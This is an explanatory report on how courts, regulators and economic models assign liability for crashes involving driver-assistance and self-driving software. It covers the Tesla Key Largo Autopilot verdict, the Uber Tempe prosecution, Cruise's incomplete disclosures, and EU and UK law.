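In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in a case against Tesla, explains Florida's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the claimant has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided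 the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Some other states always require proof of an alternative design.

The risk-utility test is in effect a counterfactual replay with another model in the car. In the example, the obvious alternative is a model that reacts in 0.5 seconds, which would have slowed the impact but not prevented it, so it supports a claim for the extra injuries but not for the collision. Her lawyer would prefer to compare the car with one that reacts in 0.36 seconds, which would have stopped in time, but the developer would answer that nobody sold such a car.

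Florida claimants must also show that the injury would not have happened but for the defect. Taken literally, this would let both companies in the example escape liability for the collision, since each could argue that the other's fault alone would have caused it. American courts generally make an exception when either cause alone was enough to produce the harm, and treat both as causes. They often do this by asking whether each was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase that also appears in the Florida ruling.

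There is no formula for assigning percentages of fault, and the methods for dividing blame are nowhere near accurate to one percentage point. Yet one point can determine whether an injured person recovers anything. In most states, including Florida since 2023, a person who bears more than half of the fault for their own injury recovers nothing. If a jury assigned a careless pedestrian 50% of the fault, she would receive half of her damages, but at 51% she would receive nothing.

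### A dropped phone in Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S was travelling along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida. The driver had switched on Autopilot, which had a maximum speed of 45 mph on such roads, but he was pressing the accelerator and the car was doing 62 mph (100 km/h). He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing next to it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died. Her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered severe injuries.

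Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon settled with the driver and sued Tesla. The two sides agreed on much of what happened. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning of them and did not brake. The driver admitted he had not been looking. He would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 m) away, a distance the car would cover in 11 seconds at 62 mph.

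In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often restored it by pulling over and shifting into park, then back into drive. It had already locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies the two main theories of defect. The first is that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, although the owner's manual told them to use its steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads. The second is that Tesla did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. The plaintiffs pointed out that General Motors already restricted its system, Super Cruise, to suitable roads. Tesla replied that industry guidance left it to the driver to decide where to use such a system.

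### What would another design have changed?

The plaintiffs' forensic engineer also argued that the crash would have been avoidable, or at least much less severe, if the car had braked or sounded a warning when it detected the obstacles. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that a video made from the car's data shows it detecting a vehicle from about 170 feet (52 m). The stopping-distance formula gives a rough check of the engineer's claim. The table assumes braking at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 seconds if the car brakes by itself, or 1.4 seconds if the driver brakes after a warning.

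| Speed | Car brakes by itself | Driver brakes after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 62 mph | Hits the Tahoe at 32 mph | Hits the Tahoe at 54 mph |
| 45 mph | Stops about 15 m short | Hits the Tahoe at 16 mph |

At the actual speed, automatic braking would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have removed about three-quarters of the car's energy. A warning at that distance would have come too late to help much. The driver also made a large difference by pressing the accelerator, because at 45 mph automatic braking would have stopped the car.

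Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that the comparison is unfair because no car on sale in 2019 would have braked for a vehicle parked off the road while the driver was pressing the accelerator. If that is correct, automatic braking was not a realistic alternative design. The argument is weaker against the other two theories, since a company can restrict its software to certain roads or lengthen a lockout without a better sensor.

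But replaying the crash with those changes is much harder, because the result depends on what the driver would have done. One expert thought that Autopilot should switch off for a week after three lockouts. Without Autopilot, the driver might have left the phone on the floor or reached for it anyway. The plaintiffs' other main expert, Missy Cummings, conceded that nobody could know for certain, and that no study showed Tesla drivers reaching for dropped objects more often than other people.

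A civil claimant only has to show a probability above 50%. Figures showing that a safer design more than halves the number of such crashes would meet that standard, but nobody in the case had them. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the experts' evidence about complacency was still enough to put before a jury. She also rejected Tesla's argument that the driver was the only cause, because under Florida law a cause does not have to be the only one or even the main one.

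### The missing recording

The plaintiffs almost went to trial without the data behind the video. Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a file of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted.

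Tesla said it had searched its servers for the car's identification numbers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file, according to an April 2025 order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the Highway Patrol and hired a hacker known for recovering data from damaged Teslas. Within minutes, he found the deleted data on a copy of the computer's contents, and confirmation that Tesla had received the upload.

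The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she made the company pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering it. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and told the jury that the video helped Tesla's case because it showed how much time an attentive driver would have had. The plaintiffs' lawyer used the same video to show that the car had failed to warn anyone. Both readings are correct, and the recording established what the car had detected, but the jurors still had to decide what a driver and a car company each owed to two people standing by the road.

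### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, after a three-week trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, a Florida jury put 67% of the fault on the driver and 33% on Tesla. The driver was no longer a defendant, but Florida juries can assign fault to people who are not in court, and each defendant pays only its own share. Hanson Bridgett, a law firm, reports the damages before they were divided by fault, and Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports the amounts Tesla owes.

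| | Total damages | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |

On the plaintiffs' account, the crash required both a distracted driver and a car that did not prevent it. Shapley's method would therefore divide responsibility equally between them, but the jury in effect assigned the driver twice as much as Tesla. This split determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed. The rest was punitive damages, which the jury did not have to divide with the driver because they are meant to punish a defendant's own conduct.

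The bystanders also benefited from a rule that would have worked against the driver. In most states, a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% at fault would recover nothing. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers themselves.

In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot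 crash verdict* reports. With that limit, Tesla would owe about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

Tesla's strongest challenge is probably to the punitive damages. Its post-trial motion cites a Florida rule that reserves them for a reckless disregard for life comparable to manslaughter, and a 2025 decision in which a state appeals court rejected such damages against Tesla on what the company calls a materially identical record. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) also argues that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible, and emphasizes that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The point about the driver is weaker, because a company can bear a third of the fault and still have acted recklessly.

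If the courts upheld the verdict and kept some punitive damages, but otherwise cut the award as far as Tesla asked in that motion, the company would owe about $46 million. That is less than the $60 million settlement that the plaintiffs offered and Tesla refused, according to Fortune (2025).

One jury's percentages are weak evidence of what the next jury would decide. Tesla had earlier won two trials over alleged design flaws and settled at least four other cases, including the one over the Mountain View crash.

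### Why only the operator was prosecuted after Tempe

In the Tempe crash, as in the one in Key Largo, a phone had distracted the person at the wheel, the software detected what was ahead but did not stop for it, and the company had done little about inattention it could have noticed. But because Uber settled, the public dispute over responsibility moved to the criminal courts.

Criminal courts do not divide fault into percentages. A prosecutor has to prove every element of an offence against a particular defendant beyond reasonable doubt. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from the local prosecutor because of a conflict of interest, announced in a letter that there was no basis for criminal liability for Uber, but did not explain why. In 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment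 in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take. That is much easier to prove against someone streaming a television show at the wheel than against a company in which one manager cut the crews, another neglected the recordings and a third approved the braking delay. Each decision might look like an ordinary business judgement. Uber also benefited from the timing, because the county attorney cleared it eight months before the NTSB published its findings about the company's weak safety management.

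There are good reasons to require strong proof for a criminal conviction, and the operator's conduct was bad enough to justify a charge. But criminal prosecutions tend to focus on the person whose failure is simplest to describe. If a crash leads only to criminal proceedings, the public record will probably understate what the company did.

### The European directive

The European Union's revised product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products "regardless of fault" (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, 2025). Products on the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. Retraining the driving network of a car already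 on the road could therefore bring the car under the new rules.

Because software counts as a product, the pedestrian in the example could sue the model's developer even if another company had built the car. The developer also remains responsible for defects caused by its later updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety. It has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone, not just the company, to discover the defect. Developers of learned controllers are likely to rely on this defence when a network fails on an unusual input.

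A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and the court can require it in a form that is easy to understand. This matters for driving logs that only the developer can decode. The directive also lets courts presume part of the claimant's case:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant does not disclose evidence as ordered | A defect |
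| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The causal link |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

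The first row would have put pressure on Tesla in the dispute over the crash file, although the company could have argued that it cannot disclose what it cannot find. Defendants can rebut every presumption, as Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes. In the case of the car and the van, the pedestrian might use the last row to ask the court to presume that the slow model caused the collision. The developer could then show with arithmetic that the weak brakes would have caused it anyway. The presumptions make up for missing evidence, but here the evidence is complete and the difficulty is deciding what counts as a cause, which the directive leaves to national law.

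The directive also treats shared fault differently from Florida's law. If a defect and a third party's carelessness both contributed, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation and has to recover the other party's share itself. Under this rule, a court that found Autopilot defective would have made Tesla responsible for all of the victims' compensation, not a third of it. The percentages would have determined only how much Tesla could recover from the driver. However, European courts award much less for pain and suffering and rarely award punitive damages.

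Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and they cannot make its rules stricter or more lenient unless it allows them to. In June, Jones Day listed draft bills in Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia and Lithuania, among others, while Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* described many states as not progressing. A claimant generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if a country misses the deadline, victims there may have to rely on the old law until the new one is in force. Courts would interpret the old law in line with the directive as far as they can.

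In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume a causal link between a company's fault and what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the member states and the European Parliament to agree, and it formally did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence claims over AI. The new presumptions for defective products do not help someone hurt by a company's careless use of a system that was not defective.

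### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 establishes who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle's driving before any incident occurs. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and legally without a human controlling or monitoring it. The Act requires safety principles that hold such vehicles to at least the safety level of "careful and competent human drivers", the kind of standard reference drivers are meant to represent. Each authorised vehicle has an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle breaks traffic rules, the regulator can fine that company, order changes or suspend the authorisation.

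A person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" while the car drives itself and cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives. That person must still be fit to take over when the car gives proper notice, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for oversight. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or provide false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

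These rules would not have protected the person at the wheel in Tempe or Key Largo. Uber's car was a prototype under test and Autopilot needed constant supervision, so neither could have qualified as self-driving, and both people would have counted as ordinary drivers. The Act does address one complaint about Tesla by restricting marketing that could make people think an unauthorised vehicle can drive itself. This restriction might prohibit a name such as "Autopilot".

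Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must first compensate the victim, who does not need to prove a defect or anyone's negligence. The car only needs to have been a partial cause. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the developer or the brake manufacturer. The pedestrian in the example would be paid without having to explain the brakes' role, although a court could reduce the amount if she had been careless herself. The insurer would then have to deal with two faults that were each enough to cause the accident, but it has the money and engineers to dispute who was responsible.

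Most of the 2024 Act is not yet in force. In June 2025, the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027 and would bring forward small commercial pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The 2027 target depends on secondary legislation, including the safety principles that will determine what "careful and competent" means in practice.

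### Safety reports in court

Britain's planned inspectors are not allowed to give opinions on blame or liability. In the United States, the NTSB can state an accident's probable cause, but federal law bars the use of any part of its report as evidence in a claim for "damages resulting from a matter mentioned in the report". The agency's regulations apply this bar only to reports that contain its conclusions, so its factual reports remain admissible. Its investigators can testify about what they found but not about what they think caused the accident. After a crash like the one in Tempe, a civil jury could therefore see how the software had classified the pedestrian from second to second, but not the NTSB's finding that the operator's distraction was the probable cause.

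The rule applies only to civil claims, so it does not protect an operator who faces prosecution. It also seems not to cover a report about a different crash. After the 2016 crash near Williston, the NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit driver-assistance systems to suitable conditions and monitor drivers better. The plaintiffs in the Key Largo case cited these recommendations to argue that Tesla had known of the risk, not to prove what caused the Key Largo crash.

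Supporters give two main reasons for the separation. One is that the NTSB does not hold a trial. The parties cannot cross-examine its staff, and jurors might adopt an official conclusion that was written to prevent accidents. The board's decision to call one failing the probable cause and another a contributing factor could matter a great deal to a defendant, even if that ranking had little to do with legal fault. The other reason is that the board needs cooperation. It relies on manufacturers to help decode their data, and people may speak less openly if their words could lead to a damages award.

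Even with the rule, cooperation has limits. In April 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla from the Mountain View investigation because the company had published information about the crash while blaming the driver. The separation is also expensive for victims. A manufacturer can take part in an NTSB investigation but claimants and their lawyers cannot, and claimants have to pay their own experts to establish causes that a neutral agency has already analysed.

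English courts treat air accident reports differently. In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), a claim over a fatal biplane crash, the Court of Appeal allowed the claimant to use the official investigators' report, including its opinions, and left the trial judge to decide how much weight to give it. This is less risky in England because a judge usually decides such claims without a jury. The case for excluding the board's conclusions is stronger before an American jury, but it depends on claimants getting the underlying data early. In the Key Largo case, getting the data took more than five years and a hacker's help.

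## How does attribution change what developers do?

Developers decide how much to spend on safety partly by estimating what future crashes will cost them. That depends on how much of each crash investigators and courts will attribute to their products. Suppose the developer in the example could speed up its model's reactions for 500 per car, which would prevent 900 of expected harm over the car's life. Society would gain 400 per car. A developer that bears the whole loss will make the fix, but one that bears a third of it won't, because it would spend 500 to save 300. The fix saves the developer money only if its share of the loss is above about 56%.

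### Why shares leave too little reason for care

The rest of the loss might fall on the brake manufacturer and the road authority, but neither can change the model. When several parties' actions together determine an outcome, economists speak of a team production problem, a term that Friedman (2018), in *Reforming Torts and Reducing Accidents*, applies to accidents. Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed how general the problem is. A party that pays a fixed share of the harm keeps spending on safety until

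share × harm prevented by a little more care = cost of that care

For society, the best level of care is where

harm prevented by a little more care = cost of that care

A party has enough reason to take care only if its share of the loss is 1. The shares of a single loss add up to 1, so at most one party can meet this condition. Border points out in his lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* that this short argument covers only payments that change smoothly with the outcome, and gives a longer proof for other payments.

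Dividing liability according to each party's responsibility can lead parties to take too little care or too much. *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem) finds that they take too little when one precaution can substitute for another. They take too much when the precautions complement each other, because each party competes for a smaller share of liability. If the pedestrian comes into view at 32 m, a faster model or stronger brakes would each prevent the collision, so each company may leave the fix to the other. *Tortfest* (Dillbary, 2013) argues that diluting liability in this way can sometimes benefit society, but that is a minority view.

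Holmstrom's proof covers only payments that depend on the joint outcome alone, so courts can avoid his result by looking at what each party did. Suppose the law requires every fix that prevents more harm than it costs, and a party that has made all such fixes pays nothing. If the others have met this standard, a developer that skips the 500 fix is the only careless party and pays for the whole 900, so making the fix is now cheaper.

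This works only if courts weigh costs and benefits thoroughly and accurately, as an article from the Cato Institute acknowledges. Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, doubts that they can. A court would have to decide, for example, whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how much testing a new material needs. It would also have to find out what the developer did.

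A party that pays nothing for an error has the weakest incentive to prevent it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this problem in AI systems that act through several layers of software. The person who approves the last step may be liable, while the designer of the memory component that caused the error is not. The paper also concludes that no country has deliberately allocated liability across these layers. Investigators who attribute every crash to the person supervising the software would weaken its developer's incentive in the same way.

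### Shavell's payments to the state

Shavell proposes a way to make each side bear the whole loss. If two automated cars collide and their owners, A and B, each lose $25,000, the crash costs society $50,000.

| Rule | A's own loss | A pays | A receives | A's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $25,000 | $0 | $0 | $25,000 |
| Each compensates the other | $25,000 | $25,000 to B | $25,000 from B | $25,000 |
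| Each pays the state for the other's loss | $25,000 | $25,000 to the state | $0 | $50,000 |

Making A and B compensate each other changes nothing, because the payments cancel out. If they pay the state instead, each bears the full $50,000 and has the right incentive to buy a safer car and travel less. Manufacturers could make the payments and recover them through a fee per mile. A negligence standard would not limit travel in this way, because a manufacturer that met it would have no liability costs to pass on.

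Shavell also concludes that ordinary strict liability for manufacturers would do no better than no liability, because buyers would still demand safety to avoid their own losses. That assumes buyers can judge how safe a car's software is, which is doubtful when even investigators need the developer's help to read its logs.

The proposal has other weaknesses. Victims would receive nothing from the other side and would have to rely on their own insurance. The two owners could also save $50,000 between them by hiding the crash. Shavell expects electronic records to prevent this, but that depends on someone keeping the records honestly. The proposal also adds little in a case like the car and the van, where the pedestrian suffers nearly all the harm. Shavell thinks ordinary strict liability may work tolerably well there if careless victims lose their claims, but the model's developer and the brake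 manufacturer would still have to share the damages.

### What formal models predict

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2019) models a lawmaker who sets the liability rule, a manufacturer that chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers who respond. In the model, as the share of automated cars in traffic rises to about 70%, the manufacturer makes them safer because it pays for more crashes. Human drivers take less care around automated cars than around one another, but the total crash rate still falls.

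In one version, the public buys fewer automated cars when they crash more. Of the three rules compared, the one hardest on the manufacturer produced the fewest crashes and the largest market share for automated cars, 36%. Their share was 32% under the rule with the lowest total cost and 28% under the rule hardest on human drivers. But this version leaves out the price of the car, and the researchers warn that very strict rules may halt the technology early on.

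Dawid, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous vehicles policy and safety investment*, included the vehicle's price and got a less encouraging result. When the manufacturer bears a larger share of the damage, it invests more in safety but also charges more, so more people keep driving themselves. If safety is cheap to improve, the manufacturer already invests heavily, so the lost sales matter more than the added safety and total accidents rise. The best share for the manufacturer to bear is then zero, but it is 100% if safety is expensive to improve. The right policy therefore depends on the cost of improving safety, which developers know much better than lawmakers do.

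Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, calibrated a model to the US car market and found that stricter liability makes automated cars safer in the long run but slows early investment and delays their launch. Liability that is too strict can prevent the launch altogether. In the model, a negligence standard encouraged early investment without reducing safety later.

These predictions rest on assumptions that nobody has tested on real developers. Di and colleagues based their crash rate for human drivers on recorded incidents, but based their rate for automated cars on cases in which Waymo's software needed human intervention. These two kinds of event are not comparable. Dawid and colleagues confirmed their main findings in 59 of 60 checks, but the checks varied the numbers within one model, which has a single manufacturer of automated cars.

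Evidence from practice comes from other industries and is mixed. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite a 1988 survey in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to improve their products, and an equal number said it had kept them from introducing new ones. In health care, one study found that weaker liability reduced innovation by suppliers, while a study of medical implants found that stronger liability reduced it. None of these studies measures how a finding about a crash changes what a developer of automated cars spends on safety. Uber changed its braking rules after the Tempe crash, but it was facing a death, public criticism and a federal investigation at once, so the change does not show what liability alone would have done.

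### Evidence that developers control

Developers also influence how much of the loss they bear by deciding what to log, how long to keep it and who may replay it. Suppose the law makes the developer pay for all the harm its slow model causes, but the logs are so sparse that victims can prove their case only half the time. The fix costs 500 but would save the developer only 450 on average, so the developer has no financial reason to make it. Better logs would make the fix worthwhile, but the developer would have to pay for them and would face more successful claims.

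The same problem can discourage a company from investigating its own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI systems, describes how companies hide forensic findings that might become evidence of negligence. It cites signs of this in cyber insurance, where firms limiting their liability may prefer lawyers to safety engineers. Its suggested remedies include mandatory disclosure and a government database for anonymous incident reports.

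Courts can reduce the advantage by presuming a defect when a company does not produce its data, as the new European directive allows. But this presumption helps only if the company should have had the data, so rules on what to record and for how long have to come before rules on disclosure.

### What Cruise left out

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, the company had a video of the whole event. According to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate its response, Cruise intended to play the full video in its meetings with regulators, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reports that Cruise never told regulators in words that the car had dragged her, preferring to let the "video speak for itself". Gizmodo quotes the law firm's finding that when the video froze, "Cruise employees remained silent".

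Cruise also showed journalists an incomplete video. The law firm attributed this to the company's fixation on blaming the human driver who hit the pedestrian first. That focus drew attention away from the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 documents (Rogerson, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, 2024). It concluded that Cruise had not intended to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to officials (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). The finding about intent deserves caution because, as the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes, Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and the report contains nothing about General Motors' internal discussions. Even with the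 company's cooperation, the inquiry could not establish exactly what Cruise's remote staff saw that evening, according to a later Fortune article (2024).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on October 24, 2023. According to Luu's condensed version of the law firm's report, the department claimed that Cruise had not disclosed the car's movement after the first impact and had shown only part of the video. Cruise stopped operating and replaced its senior managers, and the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened inquiries.

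In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports. Two months later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and accepted a $500,000 fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with an account based mainly on bad connections and poor judgement. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing its cost and growing competition.

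Cruise's fines were small for a company of its size, and the suspension of its permit was a much stronger reason to be candid. But officials suspended the permit partly because they discovered what Cruise had left out, so another developer could conclude either that it should disclose everything or that it should record less.

### Counting a crash before explaining it

Reporting rules can limit self-serving attributions by requiring a report before anyone has agreed on a cause. Without such a rule, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second earlier. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) prevents this by covering any qualifying crash in which the system was engaged within the previous 30 seconds. The order also counts failed or aborted attempts to engage the system, and it covers crashes in which the car hit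 nothing itself but allegedly contributed to another vehicle's collision. The fatal crash in Katy falls within these rules even though the driver had overridden the software.

The current version took effect on June 16, 2025. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of hearing about them, even if they have not verified the facts. The deadline used to be one day (Mayer Brown, 2025). The extra time may make first reports more accurate, but it also gives a company longer to settle on a favourable account. Penalties can reach $27,874 a day for each violation, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

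Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation that the government would repeal the order, and notes that the amendment kept the order's basic structure while easing some duties. NHTSA still treated this version as current in a 2026 filing and took public comments on the reporting requirements until June 25, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* (2026). The order runs for three years from April 24, 2025, so it will lapse in 2028 unless NHTSA renews it.

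Crash reporting still has two gaps. If a car with only driver assistance crashes and has to be towed, the crash need not be reported unless someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep confidential three items that outsiders need to work out what went wrong: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its designers intended, and the written account of the crash.

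### When the model gets all the blame

A report under the order shows only that the software was involved in a crash, so readers who treat it as a finding of fault will blame the model for crashes that other drivers caused.

Blaming the model for everything can also leave cheaper solutions unused. Suppose the road authority could prevent the same 900 of harm by banning parking near the crossing, at a cost equivalent to 200 per car. If the developer always pays for the whole loss, the authority has no financial reason to act, and the developer spends 500 on a problem the authority could have solved for 200. In Mountain View, a finding that covered only Tesla's software would have left out the crushed barrier cushion, which could have injured the next driver whatever car they were in.

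Shavell cites an estimate that driver behaviour causes 94% of crashes, but notes the objection that some of these resulted from dangerous roads, bad weather or pedestrians' mistakes. Such crashes could continue after software replaces the driver. In simulations by Di and colleagues, improving roads for automated cars led both the manufacturer and human drivers to take less care, but crashes still fell. Road improvements can therefore be worthwhile even if developers respond by spending less on their cars.

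Excessive blame could also delay a useful system, as it does in Dawid and Muehlheusser's model. But a delay leads to more deaths only if the system is safer than the drivers it would replace, and a developer's own comparison is weak evidence that it is. Di and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about liability already makes manufacturers program their cars very cautiously, but their evidence is YouTube videos about Waymo.

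*Sharing Residual Liability* finds that sharing the loss may be the best available rule when, among other conditions, the parties are similarly able to avoid the harm. That condition might hold for two companies that built parts of the same car, but it fits a developer and an injured child much less well.

### Independent access to logs and simulators

Both kinds of error are easier to correct if someone without a stake in the answer can examine the evidence. Besides the logs, investigators need the software version that was running and a simulator that can run it. With these, they could have repeated Waymo's comparison for the Santa Monica crash at a lower approach speed, or tested whether the Cruise robotaxi would have stayed where it was if it had classified the impact correctly.

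Developers have legitimate objections to releasing their software publicly, because it is valuable and would help competitors. Investigators could instead run it on the developer's premises and publish the settings and results but not the code. They would still have to check that the developer's simulator is reliable. This work takes skilled staff, so regulators might reserve it for deaths, serious injuries and repeated failures of the same kind.

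A harder objection is that developers will record less if outsiders can read everything. A required minimum log would reduce that risk. It should cover what the software detected, what it commanded, how the actuators responded and what any remote staff saw. Lawmakers could also keep the investigators' conclusions, but not the data, out of damages claims, as US law does with NTSB reports.

Nobody has measured whether such access makes developers invest more in safety, though Britain's planned inspectors could eventually provide a test. The economic case for access is still strong, because a negligence standard gives developers the right incentive only when a court can find out what they did. If outsiders could rerun the crash with a faster model, the developer in the example would expect to pay for more of the harm its slow model causes, and the 500 fix would be more likely to pay for itself.
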